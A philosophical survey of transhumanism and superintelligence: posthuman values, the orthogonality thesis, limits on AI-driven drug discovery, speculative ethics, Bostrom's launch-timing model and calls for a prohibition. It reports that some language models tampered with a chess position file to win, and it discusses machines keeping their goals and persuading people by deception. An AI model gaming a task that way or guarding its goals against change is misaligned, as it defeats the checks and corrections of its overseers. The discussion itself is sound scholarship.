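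Roden's disconnection thesis is that posthuman lives could be beyond our understanding, or could have values that we cannot compare with ours. Posthumans might not experience themselves as lasting individuals. Ethical theories about persons, their rights and their virtues would then not apply to them. Roden sees a paradox here, because people who hold such theories can't take account of values beyond their reach but have a duty not to ignore them.

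Followers of the philosopher Donald Davidson would object that we couldn't recognise something as a mind with values if we couldn't interpret it. Roden answers that posthumans might be interpretable in principle, though not necessarily by us. He also denies that human thought has a fixed boundary, since new tools keep extending it. Posthumans could become disconnected from us because nobody had built the tools for understanding them in time.

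He concludes that we can evaluate posthuman life only by becoming posthuman or by being there when posthumans emerge. He thinks becoming posthuman is better, because we might then be able to shape the result, and that refusing means rejecting something without knowing its value. He allows that caution might justify refusing, but only if we knew what the worst case was, which he argues we can't.

The last step is weak because, although we don't know the worst way to be posthuman, we know some outcomes would be bad enough, such as permanent agony or the death of everyone alive. The argument would also support any irreversible change we didn't understand, including one that led to misery. Becoming posthuman wouldn't settle the matter for the person deciding, either. If Roden is right that the values can't be compared, a posthuman could report only that its life was good by posthuman standards.

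### A chimpanzee offered a human life

Suppose that a treatment could slowly turn an adult chimpanzee into a human. The chimpanzee's present wants give it some good reasons to accept, because human life brings steadier food, fewer violent fights and several more decades. But it would lose its companions and the pleasure of grooming them. Novels, mathematics and justice would not count in favor of the change, because the chimpanzee has no wants that they would satisfy. A human considering a posthuman life is in a similar position. Longer health is a benefit by almost anyone's present standards. The case for a posthuman life gets weaker by those standards the more its benefits depend on capacities that nobody has.

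Lewis's theory doesn't apply well to chimpanzees. An animal that could vividly imagine reading a novel would already have something like a human mind, and there is little reason to think that chimpanzees want to have different wants. People do, and they take up instruments and religions in the hope of coming to care about them. A human can therefore at least want to become someone who loves what she can't yet understand. As far as choosing is concerned, Bostrom's comparison with a child growing up is more apt than his comparison with chimpanzees.

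John Stuart Mill thought that only those who had known two kinds of life could compare them, and that they would rather be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig. But no human has lived as a pig, and the former chimpanzee would be the first creature that could claim to have known both kinds of life, if its memories survived. Even then, it would remember the pleasure of grooming with a mind that grooming no longer soothed, much as adults remember games they can no longer enjoy.

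A reversible treatment would allow a fairer test. Volunteers could live with a new capacity for a year, return to normal, and say whether they wanted it back, judging with human minds and some memory of the alternative. This might work for a better ear for music or a year without sadness. We would learn less about greater changes, because the volunteers might no longer understand what they had valued, just as a chimpanzee that had human intelligence for a year might remember that it had eaten well but could not remember why it had liked geometry.

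## Greater intelligence, better values and the solving of human problems

A posthuman life could be very good for whoever lives it and still be terrible for other people. Transhumanists who expect everyone to gain usually assume that greater intelligence would bring better values, or that it would solve problems such as disease, poverty and climate change. Either assumption could be true without the other, since a benevolent superintelligence might fail to find a cure for dementia, while an indifferent one might find it because its owners asked it to.

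### Whether reason leads to morality

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known reason to expect a more rational being to be more moral. He thought that acting wrongly involves a kind of contradiction. Suppose a man borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and his own would get him nothing. His plan works only if other people don't adopt it, so he is making an exception for himself that he cannot justify. Kant thought a perfectly rational being would see this and not make the promise.

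David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire. On his view, a thief who learns how much his victims suffer will stop only if he cares about them, and greater intelligence would make him more skilled at stealing.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, breaks the hope that a clever enough machine would turn good into three claims, all of which philosophers dispute:

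- objective moral truths exist (moral realism)
- any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them (he calls this moral cognitivism, though other philosophers use the term differently)
- any such agent that knows them will act on them (moral internalism)

Häggström calls the combination of these three claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Someone who gave each claim a 60% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all three together about a 22% chance. Häggström is sceptical of the combination but doesn't rule it out.

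Even if all three claims are true, the moral truth might not suit us. Häggström recalls a passage in *Superintelligence* where Bostrom supposes that pleasure is the only thing of value. A perfectly moral machine would then convert as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine converts nearly all of the accessible universe but leaves us a preserve, perhaps the Milky Way.

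### The orthogonality thesis

The main alternative to Kant's view in this debate is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the thesis by taking intelligence to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which can serve any purpose. If a programmer reversed the sign of a chess engine's scores, the engine would search just as hard for ways to lose. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not remain intelligent for long.

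Hume's theory would support the thesis, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. The thesis could also hold if there were moral facts that move everyone who fully grasps them, because a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning.

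A Kantian could object that Bostrom wins by definition, because his definition of intelligence leaves out moral insight. Bostrom answers that planning skill is what matters for predicting what a system will do, whether or not that skill counts as reason. That seems right for judging danger. However, his thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It refutes the claim that a superintelligence must be good, but cleverer beings could still tend to be morally better.

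The evidence from people is mixed. Gustave Gilbert, an American psychologist at the Nuremberg trials, tested the leading Nazis and put Hermann Göring's IQ at 138 and Arthur Seyss-Inquart's at 141. In 2019 the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos reported a more encouraging experiment. They grouped volunteers by their scores on a reasoning test and had them repeatedly play a game in which each player could cooperate or cheat. The high-scoring groups learned to cooperate far more than the low-scoring ones, but only when the players were likely to meet again, so that cheating would hurt them later. The high scorers had learned that cooperation was in their interest, which is the kind of skill Bostrom has in mind.

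How much the thesis matters depends on the route to superintelligence. Bostrom thinks an accurate copy of a human brain might inherit human motives, though engineers could corrupt those motives while copying or improving the brain. A machine built from scratch would not necessarily start with any human motives.

### Two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that people who warn of an AI catastrophe use the word "intelligence" in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument like this:

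1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI threatens the survival of humanity.

In their view, the first premise is about general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities and more, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. Each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but the conclusion does not follow because the two senses differ.

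Müller and Cannon then try using one sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful, because people with general intelligence can ask whether their goals are worth having, and a superintelligence should be at least as capable of this. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could come to see it as a waste of a life. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. Programs already play Go better than any human, and they are harmless because they never consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could realise this couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

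Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could question its own goal, but replies that it could only judge goals by the one it already has. A machine whose goal is as many paperclips as possible would judge each goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, and keeping its present goal nearly always leads to more. He describes one exception, in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. In return, it offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain. The first machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

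Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to accept it. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. But its intelligence would also help keep it from accepting false beliefs, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means only "leading to fewer wins at Go", the Go machine would be right to reject the claim that killing everyone is bad. Häggström admits that his defence is partly circular, because it assumes that the machine's goal is stable, which would be false if his Tall Order were true.

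People may be better at revising their goals because they have so many. In Müller and Cannon's example, an adult can let a child win at chess because she cares about the child as well as the game, and uses one concern to judge the other. A machine with a single goal has no other goal to judge it by. Present language models are more like the adult than the paperclip machine, since they learn from the writing of people with every sort of goal, and companies then train them to be helpful, honest and harmless at the same time. Reflection might change such a system a good deal, though not necessarily for the better. The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that there could be several possible end points, with a machine's starting values deciding which one it reaches, much as a ball's starting point on hilly ground decides which valley it rolls into.

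Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported in 2025 that some language models told to beat a strong chess engine sometimes tampered with the file that recorded the position instead of playing on. This shows that ability does not guarantee respect for the rules, but these models were not superintelligent, so their conduct cannot establish what a superintelligence would value.

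### Cleverer people with the same morals

Savulescu and the philosopher Ingmar Persson have a similar worry about enhanced humans. Carter and Gordon's *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* summarises their argument, first published in 2008. Persson and Savulescu argue that a small minority of people want to cause destruction on a huge scale, and that destroying things is much easier than doing enough good to make up for it. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so put the means of destruction within reach sooner. They conclude that nobody should pursue it without also pursuing moral enhancement, which would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, perhaps with drugs or genetic treatment. They think moral enhancement may well be a duty.

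Even a very small minority could matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one person in a million would destroy civilisation if they could, and one in 10,000 has the ability. If the two traits are unrelated, a population of eight billion contains on average 0.8 people with both. If enhancement made the ability ten times as common, there would be about eight. Enhancement would also produce more people who could design vaccines and catch terrorists, but they would have to stop every attempt to destroy civilisation.

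In 2011 the philosopher John Harris objected that harm is not obviously easier than benefit, citing the campaigns against smallpox and polio. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century, so the benefit of wiping it out was comparable to the harm of a world war. But the campaign took years of work by many thousands of people, and no benefit of that kind could make up for human extinction. Harris also argued, drawing on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, that people act freely only if they have the "freedom to fall". Persson and Savulescu answer that someone too kind to commit murder is no less free than a murderer.

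Harris's most important claim for transhumanists is that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement. Racists often hold false beliefs, for example, and people who mean well may do harm because they can't foresee the results. Persson and Savulescu accept that better thinking sometimes helps people act better, but deny that it is enough, because people often know what is right and don't do it. Smokers who understand the risk of lung cancer show the same gap between knowledge and action.

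Carter and Gordon try to close this gap by questioning what counts as cognitive enhancement. They describe Derek, who memorises so many sports statistics that his relationships fall apart and he can't make ordinary decisions. He knows more than most people but lacks practical wisdom, the knowledge of how to live well, so his mental life is going badly. They think real cognitive enhancement has to aim at wisdom, which is also a moral good, so it would be less dangerous than Persson and Savulescu fear. They may be right about what "enhancement" means, but a pill that improved only memory and calculation would still be dangerous in the wrong hands.

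The ethicist Elizabeth Fenton pointed out in 2010 that Persson and Savulescu's advice is hard to follow, because scientists could develop moral enhancement only by advancing the knowledge that might destroy us.

### What superintelligence is supposed to solve

Bostrom wrote in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003) that it is "hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not either solve" or help to solve. He thought that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could eliminate disease, poverty and environmental destruction. That condition would be hard to meet if Smalley was right about nanotechnology.

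The heads of AI companies make similar promises. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in "The Intelligence Age" (2024) that triumphs such as fixing the climate and discovering all of physics "will eventually become commonplace". Demis Hassabis said on American television in 2025 that disease might be ended within about a decade.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) that he expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thinks many discoveries come late because too few people are looking for them. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes.

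Amodei also describes what would limit even a very intelligent system. Cells and animals take time to grow, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, people and their laws get in the way, and nothing can break the laws of physics. He expects intelligence to get around some of these obstacles over time, but never all of them. The makers of a new drug, for example, face most of them.

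### A new drug

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, found that drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 took an average of 10.5 years from the first human trial to approval. The table combines the organization's averages for each stage with an assumed five years of laboratory work before human trials. The last column is a generous guess for an Alzheimer's drug.

| Stage | Years now | Work that thinking can shorten | What still takes time | Years with a superintelligence |
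|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 5.0 | Choosing a target, designing the molecule | Making the compound, dosing animals | 1.0 |
| Phase I, safety in a few people | 2.3 | Choosing doses, planning | Watching for side effects | 1.0 |
| Phase II, first signs of benefit | 3.6 | Picking suitable patients, analysis | Waiting for the disease to progress | 2.0 |
| Phase III, large trial | 3.3 | Finding clinics, analysis | Recruiting and treating patients | 2.5 |
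| Regulator's review | 1.3 | Writing and reading the application | Inspecting factories | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **15.5** | | | **7.0** |

The total falls by more than half, but making the machine a thousand times cleverer would save little more, because most of the remaining seven years are spent waiting. In the main trial of lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug, researchers took about two years to recruit nearly 1,800 people and then followed each for 18 months. The drug slowed patients' decline by 27%.

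Better drugs would allow smaller trials. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the drug's effect, so testing a drug that worked twice as well could take about 450 people instead of 1,800. Researchers would recruit them much faster, though each patient might still need 18 months of treatment.

A superintelligence might save even more by avoiding failures. According to the trade association, 52% of drugs pass Phase I, 28.9% of those pass Phase II, 57.8% of those pass Phase III, and regulators approve 90.6% of those. Overall, 7.9% of drugs that enter human trials are approved, or about one in 13. If a superintelligence raised the success rate in Phase II to 80%, the overall rate would rise to about 22%, or one in five. That would require knowing in advance whether a drug that works in mice will work in people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of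 proteins, shows that computers can sometimes replace experiments. But it learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over half a century, and there is no comparable collection of data on how drugs affect the whole human body.

Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later. The process was that quick because governments paid in advance and the company overlapped the trials. So some of the delay in ordinary drug development comes from money and caution, which people can change without a superintelligence. But some delay remained even in an emergency, because after giving about 30,000 volunteers the vaccine or a placebo, Moderna had to wait for enough of them to fall ill. Its main analysis rested on 196 cases.

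Transhumanists who hope for much longer lives would have to wait longest for evidence that a treatment works. If a treatment taken at 40 is supposed to keep people healthy until 150, a direct test would take more than a century. Doctors could instead use an early sign of ageing, such as a blood marker, but someone would first have to show that changing it lengthens human life. A detailed enough simulation of the body would avoid the wait, but building one would require measurements that nobody has made, as the attempts to simulate a roundworm's nervous system show.

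### Problems that need agreement

Physics leaves a lot of room for solutions to climate change. Taking a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air requires at least about 120 kilowatt-hours of energy, however well the machine is designed. Removing the roughly 37 billion tonnes that people release from fossil fuels each year would need at least about 4,500 terawatt-hours, or about a seventh of the world's electricity. Present machines need more than ten times the minimum, so a superintelligence would have plenty to improve. People would still have to build the machines, find somewhere to put the gas and agree who pays.

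Getting people to agree on a solution can already be harder than finding one. Economists have recommended taxing carbon for decades, but voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018. Polio vaccines have existed since 1955, but the virus was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025, partly because militants attacked vaccinators. Amodei is less confident about what AI can do for poverty than for disease, because he thinks the economy involves many more human constraints than biology does. He also doubts that governments would or should hand economic policy over to an AI.

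However, inventions can let people solve a problem with less agreement. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s, and many people who would never have voted for a carbon tax bought them to save money. Governments found it easier to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer because manufacturers could make substitutes. A superintelligence that invented very cheap clean power might do more for the climate than one that devised a perfect treaty. Cheap power would do less to stop a landlord from taking most of a tenant's harvest or a dictator from exporting his country's oil for his own profit.

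A superintelligence with social skills far above ours might also negotiate better than diplomats. But it could get people to agree by deceiving them or exploiting their fears, and whether it did would depend on its values as well as its skill. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, argues that people would also struggle to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, even if it wanted to follow them. A government that asked one to end world poverty would have to say whether the superintelligence may overthrow a ruler who keeps his people poor, and how much it may take from the rich without their consent.

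## Acting on an unproven possibility

Nobody has yet built a machine that could end dementia or poverty, or turned a human being into a posthuman. People still want governments, companies and scientists to fund, prepare for or forbid such developments now. Their reasoning usually starts from a supposition, which is easy to forget by the time they reach a conclusion.

### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, a critique of the ethics of nanotechnology, describes sentences that begin with something engineers might develop and end with a consequence that demands immediate attention. People guess at the development in the first half, then treat it as a fact in the second. In his clearest example, if doctors could stop people ageing, it would be fair to ask whether refusing someone the treatment was like killing them. This becomes the claim that anyone who questions anti-ageing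 research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. But the original question applied only to people who had a treatment to withhold.

Trends make the slip easier. Nordmann quotes the minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces, which recorded that paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later. The minutes also included a forecast that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020. In 2024 the Davis speech implant reached only about a fifth of the speed of ordinary speech, so the forecast was wrong, though people who had dismissed the whole field were wrong too.

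Nordmann also objects to a test that Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2006. They ask people who oppose raising human intelligence whether it would be good to lower it. Someone who opposes both seems to believe that our present level is the best one, and Bostrom and Ord think that person should explain why. Nordmann thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. People who warned about global warming had to show that the planet was warming before anyone discussed what to do, he argues, whereas Bostrom and Ord ask people to justify not preparing for a future that nobody can describe.

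In another 2006 paper, Bostrom argued that assuming artificial intelligence was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is not a reason to expect it, since engineers cannot build everything that the laws of nature allow. Later events have supported Bostrom more than Nordmann on artificial intelligence. But Bostrom's reasoning would also have supported preparing for general-purpose molecular assemblers, which nobody has built.

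Nordmann's other main complaint is that speculation uses up scarce ethical attention. He thought that talk of controlling machines by thought distracted people from deep-brain stimulation, which already changed patients' moods at the flick of a switch. He doesn't object to imagining enhanced people to ask what we value in ourselves, as long as nobody mistakes this for a forecast.

### The defence of speculation

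The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that a ban on considering unlikely scenarios would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. She thought people should focus on whatever is most valuable, and that a remote danger may deserve more attention than a current nuisance. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning supports her, because a bad enough outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is very unlikely.

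Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, largely agrees with her about priorities. He points out that a headache today is less worrying than advanced cancer a year from now. But he distinguishes thought experiments from attempts to anticipate a real technology. Savulescu and Persson imagined a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts and intervenes only to prevent serious crimes. The thought experiment helps us ask how much the "freedom to fall" is worth, but it would be a bad basis for a law about brain implants. For laws, Rueda recommends methods that involve scientists and the people affected, and consider several possible futures.

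*Speculative Ethics*, by King, Whitaker and Jones, describes one case in which speculation helped and one in which it hindered. In 1999 Francis Collins, who led the Human Genome Project, imagined a 23-year-old in 2010 whose doctor would use genetic tests to prescribe preventive drugs. Medicine had not got that far by 2010, but the project spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, which helped people write guidelines and laws in time. In nanotechnology, Eric Drexler's 1986 picture of self-copying machines turning the world into "grey goo" dominated public debate and probably drew ethicists away from questions such as whether nanoparticles are toxic. The geneticists were speculating about techniques that laboratories already used, whereas nobody had a self-copying nanomachine.

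Nordmann suggests that a scenario deserves scrutiny if it helps justify research that people are funding now. This test doesn't require estimating a probability. Superintelligent machines qualify in 2026 because large companies are openly trying to build them. Embryo selection for intelligence also qualifies because companies sell it. Loading a person's mind onto a computer barely qualifies, although researchers are mapping the brains of small animals.

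### What critics concede

Levin makes a related complaint about her fellow critics. In the interview on the Blog of the APA, she says that objecting to the consequences of enhancement gives transhumanists an "unearned argumentative edge". For example, if a critic objects that only the rich could afford radical enhancement, a transhumanist can propose subsidies. The two then argue about subsidies for a treatment that nobody knows how to make, and if the subsidies would work, the critic has no objection left.

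A critic who says "even if it worked, it would be unfair" has not conceded that it will work. But an audience that hears only about fairness may assume that it will. Critics who argue only that something is impossible risk having no objection left if it proves possible, as Landgrebe and Smith did with their prediction about human language. It is safer to argue both points separately.

### An illustrative calculation

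One way to keep the "if" in view is to give it a number. The figures here are invented. Suppose each of the two assumptions that all routes share, that intelligence is a quantity and that reasoning can improve apart from emotion and body, has a probability of 0.8. If they hold, suppose that biological enhancement leads to superintelligence with probability 0.2, brain emulation with 0.3 and machines built from scratch with 0.7. The chance that at least one route succeeds is

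1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.83.

The probability that both shared assumptions hold is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the chance that people can build superintelligence is 0.64 × 0.83 = 0.53. If the result would be good with probability 0.6, the chance that it is both achievable and good is 0.32. Someone could therefore think that every step except two of the three routes is more likely than not, and still think the whole claim is probably false.

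This multiplication treats the assumptions as independent, and they may not be. In the table, shared assumptions that "stand or fall together" are either both true or both false. Routes that stand or fall together succeed only when the most promising route, machines, also succeeds.

| What stands or falls together | Shared assumptions hold | At least one route works | Achievable | Achievable and good |
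|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| The shared assumptions | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| The routes | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

Dependence between the items raises the total probability when all of them have to be true and lowers it when one is enough. Whether superintelligence can be built and whether it would be good may also depend on each other. Suppose new evidence that machines can rapidly improve themselves raised the probability of the machine route from 0.7 to 0.9, but also suggested that the result would be harder to control, cutting the chance that it would be good from 0.6 to 0.4. The chance of superintelligence would rise to 0.60, but the chance of a good one would fall from 0.32 to 0.24.

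Small changes to the inputs matter as much as dependence does, and nobody could show that 0.8 is a better guess than 0.7. If the probabilities of the shared assumptions and of a good result were each 0.1 higher, the answer would be 0.47, and if they were each 0.1 lower, it would be 0.20.

### Why the figure doesn't settle what to do

Even a reliable figure of 0.32 would not be a reason to ignore the prospect. People insure their houses against fires that they think very unlikely. The figure also leaves a chance of 0.53 − 0.32 = 0.21 that people could build superintelligence and the result would be bad. If *G* is how good the good result would be and *B* how bad the bad one, the expected value of building it is

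0.53 × (0.6*G* − 0.4*B*).

This is positive only if the bad result is less than one and a half times as bad as the good one is good. The chance of success, 0.53, multiplies both terms, so it affects how much is at stake and how much effort the question deserves, but not whether building superintelligence is a good bet. A sceptic who lowered it to 0.05 would have reason to worry and spend less, but would still need a view about *G* and *B*.

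A well-known flaw in multiplying probabilities by payoffs is that it can justify almost any project if the promised payoff is large enough. A one in a billion chance of a benefit worth a trillion lives would outweigh the certain saving of 999 people. Small probabilities therefore need some support before they enter the calculation, so Nordmann's question about evidence still applies. But uncertainty doesn't favour doing nothing either. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in July, Ord warns against treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

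### A duty to enhance

Some transhumanists think people are obliged to pursue enhancement. Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, report that advocates often present cognitive and moral enhancement as necessary for humanity's future, given how much harm technology now lets people do. Aubrey de Grey bases the obligation on saving lives, and sees no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing one by defeating ageing.

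A duty to use an enhancement makes sense only once the enhancement exists. Until then, the duty could only be to support research, with money taken from other uses. De Grey's comparison with medicine holds for a working treatment, but if a hospital has to choose between a proven drug and research with a 1% chance of success, the two are not equal ways of saving a patient.

Lyreskog and McKeown apply L. A. Paul's argument about transformative experience to the claim that enhancement is the rational choice. They compare choosing some enhancements to a game show where you must pick an orange, fluffy box or a purple, shiny one, and want the one with more money. You know several facts about the boxes, but none that helps you choose. This is a problem for anyone who says that rational people must choose radical enhancement, but less of a problem for a duty to others to enhance, which might rest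 on effects that everyone can observe, such as fewer deaths.

According to Levin, transhumanists tell critics that everyone will be free to refuse enhancement, but treat the greatest possible enhancement as the only rational course when they make their own case. She thinks their reasons are mostly the utilitarian ones that governments give for compulsory vaccination, and fears that laws requiring enhancement would follow. The comparison is strongest for moral enhancement, which is supposed to protect other people, and weaker for memory enhancement, which mainly helps the person who has it.

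### Whether to spend the money

Levin thinks the first question is whether we may commit "massive resources" to radical biological enhancement. Drawing on Plato's idea that a society cultivates what it values and neglects the rest, she argues that funding the project would change people's priorities before anyone became posthuman. She also puts the burden of proof on the transhumanists, who say that the upgrades will come if we invest enough. The investment would yield nothing if they are wrong about how minds and genes work.

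Her two objections are slightly in tension. If radical enhancement is a fantasy, it can't cause the irreversible change to the species that she also fears, though pursuing it would still use up money and attention. Her case is strong against a large public programme to breed or engineer people beyond the human range, since each attempt would take a generation to judge. It applies less directly to AI, where companies spend mostly private money and can sell each intermediate product.

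Blackford describes the decision as one of degree. Governments can forbid, hinder, permit, prioritize or fund research, so they can refuse to fund radical enhancement without having to ban it.

### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which in this case is ageing and death. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). He counts only the interests of people already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

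His simplest model compares life expectancies. Take someone with about 40 years left, who could expect 1,400 years if superintelligence arrived safely. A lifespan of 1,400 years corresponds to a yearly risk of death of about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy young adult. If *P* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it gives more expected years as long as

(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40,

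which is true for any *P* below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400. If a safe superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. It would also fall if extra years mattered less and less to people. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, for instance, the threshold would be about 83%.

When to launch depends on how fast safety improves. In a simplified version of the argument, waiting a year is worthwhile for a person if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than their chance of dying that year multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well. About 0.8% of the world's people die each year, so if the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay has to reduce it by about 0.65 percentage points to be worthwhile for the average person. For an 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying that year, it would have to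 reduce the risk by about five points. A 20-year-old should be willing to wait for a much smaller reduction.

For many settings of his models, Bostrom concludes that developers should move quickly until they have the capability, then pause briefly before full deployment. The pause makes sense if researchers learn most about safety when they can study the actual system, so that a month of delay at that stage reduces the risk more than a month of delay now. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch.

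One critic pointed out an awkward consequence of a footnote in which Bostrom allows *P* to stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Under the model, it would then be worth killing 97% of humanity to give the remaining 3% lives of 1,400 years, since 0.03 × 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Most people would find that monstrous. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, because a company that launched a superintelligence would accept the danger for everyone, while a patient accepts it only for herself.

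Bostrom doesn't present this as his final view. In the introduction to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left out the impersonal perspective, which also counts people who might live in the future, and that the best timing overall depends on other factors too. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a defender of the approach calls it one component of a more complicated ethics.

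The omission matters because extinction would also prevent all later generations from living, while a delay of some decades would do them very little harm. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept higher risks. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for racing ahead abhorrent in present circumstances, and objects on the same grounds to a paper by Dario Amodei from around the same time.

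### The call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, according to the institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. A signatory writing in Asia Times stresses that the statement calls for a global ban, whereas a 2023 open letter requested a temporary pause. When the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on the statement, more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates and prominent figures from the political left and right. In a poll quoted under the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*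 (plex, 2025), only 5% of respondents supported fast, unregulated development.

The signatories assume that engineers may be able to build superintelligence, since there would otherwise be little point in prohibiting it, but they need not think it likely. If it turns out to be impossible, the only loss from the ban will be the useful research it stopped, which could be a lot if governments defined the ban too broadly. The first condition may also be hard to meet, because scientists usually agree that something is safe after testing it, and the ban would prevent anyone from building a superintelligence to test. Researchers could study weaker systems, but Bostrom argues for a pause at the end of development on the assumption that the most useful evidence comes late.

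The second condition adds the consent missing from the comparison with surgery. A majority could still reject a gamble that would benefit the old and the sick, or accept one that endangered people not yet born.

### Calls by AI developers for a slower pace

AI developers began asking for restraint in 2026, though not for a prohibition. In June, Anthropic called for a verifiable way to slow or pause the most advanced work. In September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would match that commitment. A few days later, according to the news site ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta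 implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

Each position takes a different set of assumptions for granted.

| Position | On feasibility | On value | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to enhance | Drugs, genes or implants can greatly improve people | Greater ability is good for its owner and for others | Fund and use enhancement |
| Bostrom's timing paper | Engineers can build superintelligence, and it could greatly extend life | Longer life is good, but the machine may kill everyone | Build quickly, then pause briefly |
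| Levin | Reason is not separable, and organisms are not information | Flourishing means flourishing as a human being | Refuse the resources |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Engineers may be able to build it | Unproven until people know how to control it | Prohibit it until both conditions hold |
| Developers asking for a slower pace | Engineers can build it, and AI increasingly helps | Good if people keep control | Continue more slowly, with outside checks |

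Developers who favour a slower pace still have to explain why they continue at all. A common answer, much like that of Chalmers's West Point cadets, is that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so it had better be someone careful. This is a version of the slip Nordmann described, from "if others build it" to "since others will build it". Unlike a forecast about ageing, though, this prediction can be self-fulfilling. If every company continues because it expects the others to, each will seem to have been right.
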